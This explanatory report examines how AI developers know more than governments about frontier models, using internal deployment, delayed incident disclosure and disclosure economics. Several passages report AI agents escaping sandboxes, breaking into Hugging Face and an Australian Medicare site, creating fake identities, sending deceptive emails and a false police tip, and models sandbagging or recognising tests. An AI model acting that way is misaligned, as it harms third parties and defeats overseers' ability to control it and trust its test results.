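# Information asymmetry between AI companies and governments, and its effect on regulation under international competition

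## What the information gap is and who the parties are

Information asymmetry means that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. In AI policy, the company that builds a model usually knows more about it than the government deciding whether to regulate it. The company knows how it trained the model, how the model behaved in tests and what its own staff use it for. Officials know what the company tells them and what they can learn by trying the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, concludes that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor new risks. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, call the development of the most advanced AI "relatively opaque to the government".

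Most of the concern is about frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) recount that they and others introduced the term "frontier model" in 2023 for models whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping someone acquire weapons of mass destruction.

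### One model from training to release

How much a government can see of an AI model depends on how far along the model is. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a good example because the company published an unusually full account of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 240 pages long and covers the model's abilities, its safety tests and the decision about who would get access.

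Anthropic first trained the model on text from the public web, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, then trained it further to act as an assistant. Staff saved and tested "snapshots" of the unfinished model. They also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which is useful for finding out what a model can do when it refuses nothing. Early signs pointed to very strong general abilities. Governments can see almost nothing of this stage. The United States tried to change that with an executive order in October 2023. As Anderljung and Korinek describe it, the order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the federal government while the work was still planned or under way, and to report how it would protect the model from theft and what its safety tests had found. President Donald Trump revoked the order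 in January 2025.

Anthropic then tested the model internally. The early signs worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage Anthropic's own computer systems. Anthropic chose the tests, ran them and judged the result.

The model passed, and Anthropic began internal deployment on February 24, six weeks before any announcement. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release. Anthropic learned a good deal from it, and found problems in its own safety processes only after staff had been using the model. Early internal versions also took a few actions that the company describes as problematic.

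Outsiders find this stage hardest to observe because customers, researchers, journalists and competitors cannot examine the model as they would a product on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, studied the main American and European rules and concluded that regulators cannot reliably determine which systems a company is running internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, but not the test data behind it. In the European Union, developers must give regulators a detailed report on a model once they place it on the market, but for a model used only in-house, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. Kwon and Casper contrast these rules with the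 oversight of nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

Before release, Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons development and loss of human control. This let some officials see for themselves, but their access depended on Anthropic's permission. Five months later, the company declined to let the British government's testing institute examine a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

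Outsiders normally learn the most about a model when it is released, but they learned less than usual about Mythos Preview. Tests had shown that it could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, meaning security holes unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected organisations, to help them defend important software. In June 2026 the company released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to a small number of trusted partners. An official who tried the public version would learn little about Mythos 5. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that companies may never release some of their most important systems.

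The gap persists after a model goes on sale because the company holds the usage logs. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of legal disputes over AI, identifies these logs as the primary source of information on how a system behaves in practice.

### Hidden information, hidden action and shared uncertainty

Economists divide information asymmetry into hidden information and hidden action, and both occur in AI. Hidden information is something only one party knows, such as faults in a used car that the seller knows about and the buyer doesn't. Hidden action is behavior the other party cannot observe, such as an insured driver becoming careless.

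Hidden information is what a company knows and the government does not, such as a model's test results. Before April 7, for example, Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do to a web browser, but a government that had neither tested the model nor heard from the company could not have known.

Hidden action is conduct that a government cannot observe, such as how carefully a company guards a model. Many developers have published safety procedures, but Kwon and Casper list whether staff follow them among the things that governments cannot reliably determine about internal deployment. Similarly, Anthropic reported that the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview took place and described its findings and limitations, but government officials have to take the company's word for how thorough it was.

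The two kinds of information gap need different remedies. Once a company shares a test result, the regulator has it. But a company has to maintain its precautions every day, so a regulator who checked its security in April knows little about it in June.

Some of the information governments lack is also unknown to the companies. Anderljung and Korinek point out that developers cannot reliably predict what a frontier model will be able to do, and often do not fully understand what it can do even after intensive testing. For example, researchers had wide access to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for nine months before anyone discovered that it reasoned much better when told to "think step-by-step". No disclosure law could have obtained that fact from OpenAI in the first month, because OpenAI did not know it. Mythos Preview raised a harder case. Anthropic concluded that the model could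 not speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. This kind of uncertainty calls for research. Requiring disclosure would help only in part, by showing officials how unsure the company is and why.

Real cases move between these categories. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Neither side knew what had happened until Anthropic detected it in late September. The incident was then hidden information for some days, until Anthropic notified the police in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting the incident had taken roughly two months. Most of that time went to detection, so the blame lies more with how closely Anthropic was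 watching its own tests than with secrecy. That monitoring was hidden action, because no outsider could have seen over the summer whether it was any good.

Governments also know things that AI companies don't. They hold intelligence on foreign hackers and classified knowledge about weapons, and CSET argues that sharing what they know could help developers secure their systems and manage risks. States also keep quiet about where they use AI in diplomacy and security, according to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026). But the company nearly always knows more about the facts that matter most for regulating a frontier model.

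### The parties

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. In China the best-known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which publish many of their models for anyone to download. This makes it easier for foreign governments to examine the finished models, but no easier to see how the companies work.

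In the United States, the main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. It began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and press reports from November 2026 call it CAISSI. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and no law sets out its duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tests frontier models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the two testing institutes lack, because it oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

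Independent evaluators stand between companies and governments. The most often mentioned are METR and Apollo Research, private research organisations that test frontier models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. Both depend on developers for access.

### Regulatory restraint and the two halves of the question

Regulatory restraint is a government's choice to refrain from imposing binding rules on AI developers. The term does not cover a company that slows its own work. A government can sign testing agreements, publish guidance and summon chief executives and still be exercising restraint, if companies may lawfully refuse.

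Requirements to report serious incidents vary in how binding they are. The AI Act sets a binding rule that providers of the most powerful models must report them to regulators. In the United States, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had passed no law on the subject. A month later, a White House task force told AI companies that disclosing incidents was mandatory. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force's statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalties, so the requirement falls somewhere between a binding rule and no rule. A legislature that passes no law because it cannot agree on a bill has not exactly chosen restraint, though the effect on companies may be the same.

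Ignorance may lead governments to hold back, since rules are hard to write for a danger that officials cannot describe. But it can also be a reason for strictness. Anderljung and Korinek argue that because industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator, companies should have to prove that the riskiest systems are safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. On that view, a government that cannot judge the danger of such a system itself should refuse permission until it is shown evidence of safety.

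The other half of the question is whether rivalry between countries makes governments more reluctant to regulate. This depends on how much a government expects to lose if its rules let a rival country gain ground in AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the earlier American policy as one of fast innovation without guardrails "in a bid to beat China". That suggests rivalry matters, but a stated motive is weak evidence. Governments have other reasons to wait, including lobbying by the companies, a general dislike of regulation and the belief that existing laws are enough.

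Some people also recommend waiting because they think it is better policy. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that democratic governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it well later. A government that took this advice could look just like one that held back because it knew too little or feared China too much. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the government is spending time and money to learn about AI.

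The main proposals for narrowing the gap are disclosure laws, incident reports to an authority, legal protection for employees who raise concerns, audits by independent outsiders, testing by government institutes before release, and information sharing between governments. Most also need verification, a way for one party to confirm another's statement without relying on its word. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* accepts that governments need reliable information about how developers build, test and deploy frontier AI. There is less agreement on who else should get it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, proposes that companies share sensitive facts only with selected parties.

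## Why governments see so little of frontier AI development

CSET contrasts frontier AI with earlier technologies that the US government helped to fund and develop, which officials learned about by taking part. Private companies build frontier AI, so officials have to learn about it from outside those companies.

### Models at work before release

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI seems to have kept one of its models in-house for longer. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), two OpenAI researchers trace a security breach to early May 2026, when the company was already running tests that involved an unreleased model. On August 6, Nolan still described a model behind the breach as secret and unreleased. If it was the same model, outsiders had gone three months without access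 to it.

The tests used agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in one of OpenAI's internal software repositories. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partly working attacks and handed tasks to each other. In June, another internal agent, running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, broke into an Australian government website.

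Most internal use is more ordinary than this, but it matters to governments too. Anthropic had reported by July 2026 that people working on its code were adding eight times as much of it per day as before AI, according to METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates. More code does not mean proportionally more research, but METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. If so, the models that staff use today affect how soon the next ones arrive, and a government that examines only released models learns of this late.

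The voluntary review that the White House agreed with leading companies in August 2026 does little to change this. Nolan reports that developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the model for months.

Companies have good reasons to hold a model back. Testing takes time, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A rule that pushed companies to release models sooner would let governments see more, but it would also give attackers the same access.

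### Progress measured in private

The companies' best measurements of their own progress are also trade secrets. One of these is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). To measure the loss, researchers give the model text that it has not seen before and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

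L = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, based on the tokens before it. A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity.

OpenAI published its record on November 22, 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a model scoring 0.99 was on average as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for a model scoring 0.76. A fall that looks small on a chart can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do.

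The speed of the fall attracted the most attention. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They had scores for 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own code. They plotted each score against the model's release date and fitted two straight lines with a break in February 2026, leaving OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast.

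The public therefore learned of the break about nine months after it happened. OpenAI's staff must have known before February, because the chart dates models by release, and the company trains and measures models before releasing them.

It is less clear what the break means, and OpenAI's chart alone cannot settle the question. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the break mostly matches what close observers already knew. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained two years of ordinary human research progress at once. A jump of that kind would not repeat. If AI is instead speeding up the research, the fast rate could continue or rise, and governments would have much less time to prepare. OpenAI's post raises the possibility of an "avalanche" of further advances in pretraining as soon as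 2027.

The measurements have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

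Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when companies train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. An official who tracked only loss over those years would have concluded that little was happening.

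Two indexes of overall capability, ECI and MCI, stayed on trend in 2026 and did not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Companies keep such figures private mainly because of their competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. A month earlier, however, Anthropic had redacted most of the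 evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could speed up other developers.

Fear of competitors explains why a company doesn't publish a number, but it is a weaker explanation for why officials lack it, since the company could share it with a government in confidence. For that to happen, the government would have to know that the number exists and ask for it, and the company would have to trust that it would not leak.

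Internal data can also make AI look less capable than the public evidence suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. The measure was the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark tests were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a test, so a government relying on the extrapolations might have overestimated how much work AI could already do unaided.

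### Small budgets and few specialists

Governments also have little money to study what they can see. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 8,000 times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million and 1,000 times UK AISI's. The comparison is rough because it sets a one-time sale against annual budgets, and because companies need much of their money to build and run models, which the testing institutes do not have to do.

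An office's size matters most when it has to search through records. OpenAI discovered the Australian break-in by going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Even if OpenAI had handed over all those records, an office with $10 million a year could hardly have searched them.

An agency also needs specialists to understand what a company does disclose. CSET wants CAISI to have the money and staff to lead in testing, and ideally to do its own research on reducing risks, so that it can understand companies' decisions in depth. Without specialists, a regulator can check that a company has submitted a safety report but can't judge whether the report's reasoning is sound.

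Nolan reports that in July 2026, while the British institute was testing how well two models could carry out cyberattacks, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier.

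Money would not have prevented all of this, since much richer companies made similar mistakes that summer. Money also does not guarantee access. UK AISI had a larger budget, but Anthropic still declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Companies decide what to report, and when

When something goes wrong inside a company, the government usually relies on the company to disclose it. According to CSET, companies may hide what their models can do for competitive reasons, and may hesitate to report harm because it damages their reputation. A series of incidents with unreleased models in the summer of 2026 showed how much depends on the company's own judgement.

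The best known incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On July 21 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, says the model had broken out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing, and reached the internet. The OpenAI researchers traced the origins of this breach to early May. They explained the agents' message board at a security conference in August, about three months after it began. Until then, only OpenAI could have found the message board.

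OpenAI then searched its earlier training and testing for similar behaviour, and found the Australian case. Information Age reconstructed most of what happened from documents that the Australian government released in November. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, personal information or passwords.

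OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. The company first told the Australian government 29 days later, on September 10, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They spent the next working days confirming that the flaw was real. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email, three months after the break-in.

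OpenAI had easier ways to reach the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September and, by Marles's account, did not mention the incident. The same article reports that the model had reached four government systems in all. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

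When the case became public, Kobie (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that disclosure had taken "way too long" (*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). On September 28, OpenAI apologized for both the intrusion and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

For up to 54 days of the delay, OpenAI did not know about the break-in because its monitoring had missed it, so a duty to report incidents would not have helped. Such a duty could have shortened the next 29 days, when the company knew and chose to wait. The government's own slow procedures caused the last nine days. OpenAI might have found the break-in much later, or never, if the Hugging Face incident had not led it to look.

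In August, Meta became the third large developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. Nolan recounts that Irregular, an outside firm, had set up the test environment wrongly, which gave the model internet access. The public did not learn which company's systems the model had entered.

On September 16 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 19 other organisations wrote to the US Senate that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about models escaping control before release. The groups were campaigning for mandatory rules and gave no examples of concealment in their letter. The Medicare break-in would have been a fitting example, because OpenAI had already known about it for at least five weeks and the public learned of it only eight days after the letter.

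Companies can also tell a government promptly when they choose to. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first. They withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and secures sensitive networks for the United States, used the early notice to urge the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards.

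Telling the government about the cryptographic weaknesses was easier for the companies than admitting to the Medicare break-in. The discovery showed what their models could do, and nobody could blame them for weaknesses in other people's mathematics. They were also dealing with their home government, and the danger to national security was obvious. In the Australian case, OpenAI had to report that its own agent was the intruder. One case of each kind is not enough to show which of these differences mattered most.

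Even in the good example, other countries depended on the United States for information. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after the United States had briefed it. A country that the United States had not briefed would have had to wait for the announcement, which named no algorithms.

### What the developers do not know either

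Even if developers disclosed everything, governments would understand frontier models only partly, because developers do not fully understand them either. Pachocki describes pretraining as simpler than conventional software design but less interpretable. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If OpenAI had given its loss curve to every government in early 2026, officials would have known that loss was falling faster, but not that a score near 0.76 would bring breakthroughs in mathematics.

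The July tests in Britain show the same limit. UK AISI ran the models itself and could see what they did, but its researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets. The companies may not have had an explanation either.

At Anthropic, METR saw evidence that the public did not, and reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain. The public and most officials knew even less because Anthropic had redacted so much, but removing the redactions would have given them the same ambiguous evidence.

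Tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Models are also getting better at recognising some tests. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment from November 2026 in which three researchers had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that knows its behaviour is being checked may behave better than in ordinary use. The company could then be misled by its own test results and, by reporting them accurately, mislead others too.

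### What governments know and companies do not

Governments hold some of the information needed to assess frontier models, most clearly on weapons. A company can see how its model answers questions about a nuclear device or a dangerous pathogen, but its staff may not know whether an answer is right or reveals anything that isn't already public. The people who can judge that work with classified material, so neither the company nor the government could assess the danger alone. For this reason, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and CSET wants CAISI and the national laboratories to continue using classified datasets to test for chemical and biological risks.

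Intelligence agencies also know more than AI companies about who is trying to steal the models. CSET warns that the Chinese government could quickly adapt a stolen American model to its own purposes, and that securing models against attackers with a state's resources could take years. Agencies cannot always share what they know, because a warning may reveal how they obtained it. CSET suggests they could at least pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities. In return, companies can share what they see of attacks on their own systems. Microsoft and OpenAI already work together to monitor such activity.

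The US government also keeps some of its own rules secret. President Trump's order of June 2026 allowed officials to classify the tests that determine which models count as "covered" frontier models, and left the decision to the director of the NSA. The administration does not plan to publish the review framework that followed. One of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that reportedly decide which models the framework covers. Officials discussed the framework with only a handful of companies, so a smaller developer may not know whether the government would want to see its next model.

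## How a government decides when it cannot see the risk

A government that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous must still decide whether to regulate it. Economists analyse such choices by comparing the expected loss from each option, weighting each possible loss by its probability.

Suppose a new model is dangerous with probability p, and a dangerous model would cause a loss L. The government can impose a rule that prevents the loss. The rule costs C, for instance in delayed products and paperwork, even if the model turns out to be harmless. It also costs R, the cost of falling behind, which is the loss the government expects if its rules let a rival country gain ground in AI. Holding back costs pL on average, while regulating costs C + R for certain. A government that wants the lower expected cost regulates only if

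pL > C + R

Take p = 0.1, L = 100 and C = 8, in any unit. Holding back has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. Without a rival, R = 0 and the rule leads to a loss of 8, so the government regulates. If R = 5, the rule leads to a loss of 13, so the government holds back. The danger from the model and the government's limited knowledge of it are the same in both cases.

### What the truth is worth

Now suppose the government can find out whether the model is dangerous before it decides. It would regulate a dangerous model, because a loss of 100 exceeds the cost of the rule in either case, and it would not regulate a safe one. The government's expected cost falls to p(C + R).

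With R = 0, the government's expected cost is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 with the information and 8 without it, so the information is worth 8 − 0.8 = 7.2. With R = 5, the expected cost is 0.1 × 13 = 1.3 with the information and 10 without it, so the information is worth 10 − 1.3 = 8.7.

| R | Cost of regulating | Expected cost of holding back | Choice without information | Expected cost with information | Value of information |
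|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | Regulate | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | Either | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 13 | 10 | Hold back | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 28 | 10 | Hold back | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 92 | 100 | 10 | Hold back | 10.0 | 0 |

The information is worth most at R = 2, where regulating and not regulating have the same expected cost. Below R = 2, an uninformed government regulates, and nine times in ten it burdens a harmless model and wastes 8 + R. The information is therefore worth 0.9 × (8 + R), which rises with R. Above R = 2, an uninformed government does not regulate, and one time in ten it leaves a dangerous model alone, which costs 100 instead of 8 + R. The information is then worth 0.1 × (92 − R), which falls slowly as R rises. At R = 92 it is worth nothing, because the government would not regulate even a model it knew to be dangerous.

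A government that moderately fears its rival should spend more to learn about AI models than one with no rival. Learning would be pointless only if its fear were extreme.

These values are upper limits, because real tests make mistakes. Suppose R = 5 and a test flags 80% of dangerous models but also 10% of harmless ones. The government regulates the flagged models, 17% of the total, at an expected cost of 0.17 × 13 = 2.2. The dangerous models that the test misses make up 2% of the total and add 0.02 × 100 = 2. The total expected cost is 4.2, so the test is worth 5.8. If it caught only 20% of dangerous models, it would be worth about 0.6. Models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere, which can reduce the share of dangerous models a test catches. Researchers have observed this pattern, called sandbagging, in experiments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

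### What the example leaves out

Few rules prevent the whole loss. If a rule prevents only a share e of it, regulating makes sense only when epL exceeds C + R. In the example, a rule that prevents half the loss would save 5 on average, which is less than its basic cost of 8, so the government would not regulate even without a rival.

The government also has to estimate p. An official who put it at 0.05 would not regulate even with R = 0, while one who put it at 0.2 would regulate even with R = 5. Disagreement about the danger can therefore matter more than disagreement about the rival. The probability also depends on how carefully the company behaves, which the government cannot observe (hidden action) but might be able to change with a rule.

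Irreversible harm is the most awkward omission. The formula counts one loss of 100 the same as ten losses of 10, but a country can recover from ten small disasters and perhaps not from a very large one. Some scholars argue that if the worst outcome can be treated as infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it justifies precaution. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles AI policy. Powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it.

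### Silence as bad news

The company already has much of the information the government would pay for. Two economists argued in 1981 that, under certain conditions, an informed party will reveal what it knows without being forced to.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie on the label. A seller with 100 apples will label the box to get the full price. Buyers can then infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 apples will label the box too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues through 98, 97 and so on until only an empty box goes unlabelled.

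In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a wider class of situations, including a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is to disclose everything. Applied to AI, this suggests that developers with reassuring test results would publish them and the government would be right to suspect those that did not, so a disclosure law would be unnecessary.

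The argument works only if the company is worse off staying silent, which in the worked example depends on R. With R = 0, the government regulates models it knows nothing about, so the developer of a harmless model gains by proving it harmless. With R = 5, the government leaves unknown models alone, so developers of harmless models have no need to disclose, and developers of dangerous ones can avoid regulation by staying silent too. The government could threaten to treat silence as proof of danger, and if developers believed the threat, those with harmless models would disclose. But if most stayed silent anyway, the government would lose 13 per model by carrying out the threat, to avoid an expected loss of 10. Fear of a rival can therefore reduce voluntary disclosure as well as regulation.

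### Why voluntary reports leave things out

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, lists eight assumptions behind unravelling. Several fit frontier AI badly.

One assumption is that the informed party knows the quality of its own product. *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 finding that if some sellers don't know the quality of their products, sellers who know theirs are bad can pass for uninformed. AI developers often don't know what their models can do. When a safety report omits a danger, a regulator cannot tell whether the company is hiding it or never found it.

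Another assumption is that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Anthropic's account of how well Claude Mythos Preview could break into browsers alarmed governments but also impressed customers. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to publish frightening facts about what their models can do. They have less reason to disclose that their monitoring missed something for weeks, because that doesn't impress customers.

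Unravelling also requires that disclosure have no downside for the seller. If it does, only sellers whose quality is above some threshold will disclose. Dranove and Jin point out that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones stay silent. For an AI developer, the main downside is what competitors might learn. A company may therefore withhold a reassuring result, which makes silence harder to interpret.

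Milgrom's result also depends on the regulator noticing that information is missing. A buyer can see that a box has no label, but Kwon and Casper found that regulators cannot independently determine which internal AI systems exist. In August 2026, the Australian government could not conclude anything from OpenAI's silence about the Medicare break-in, because it did not know the company had anything to disclose.

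People may not be suspicious enough even when they can see that information is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players revealed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers assumed the withheld facts were better than they were, at least without repeated feedback. Governments get little such feedback because they seldom find out what a silent company knew.

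Other markets have similar gaps. Restaurants, for example, did not usually post their hygiene reports until regulators forced them to, according to Dranove and Jin. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of information asymmetry in AI markets, warns that companies can choose what to include in "model cards", the documents that describe their models. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits check whether companies follow these frameworks, and cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

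A legal duty to disclose would deal with some of these problems, but if testing is expensive, it could also lead companies to test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. An AI developer could likewise run fewer tests for dangerous abilities, so a duty to publish results works better alongside a duty to test.

### Talk that nobody can check

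Grossman and Milgrom assume that companies can keep quiet but cannot lie. That is reasonable for a diamond's weight, which a buyer can check on a scale, but less reasonable for a claim that staff reviewed a model thoroughly. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can verify it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when an informed party advises a decision-maker with different interests, it reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Suppose a model's risk lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and the government wants the strictness of its rules to match the risk. The company knows the risk and wants rules that are 0.1 less strict. If the government believed exact figures, a company with a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. The government would expect this and correct for it, so the company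 would lower its figure further, and soon the government would learn nothing from exact figures.

The company can still credibly send a vaguer message, such as whether the risk is below or above 0.7. The government responds to "low" with a strictness of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, the average risk in each range. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the company wants a strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so it gains nothing by lying. It prefers to say "low" when the risk is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. If the company wanted rules less strict by 0.25 or more, even this message would not be credible and the government would learn nothing. According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, full honesty is possible if the two sides want the same thing, and talk is useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

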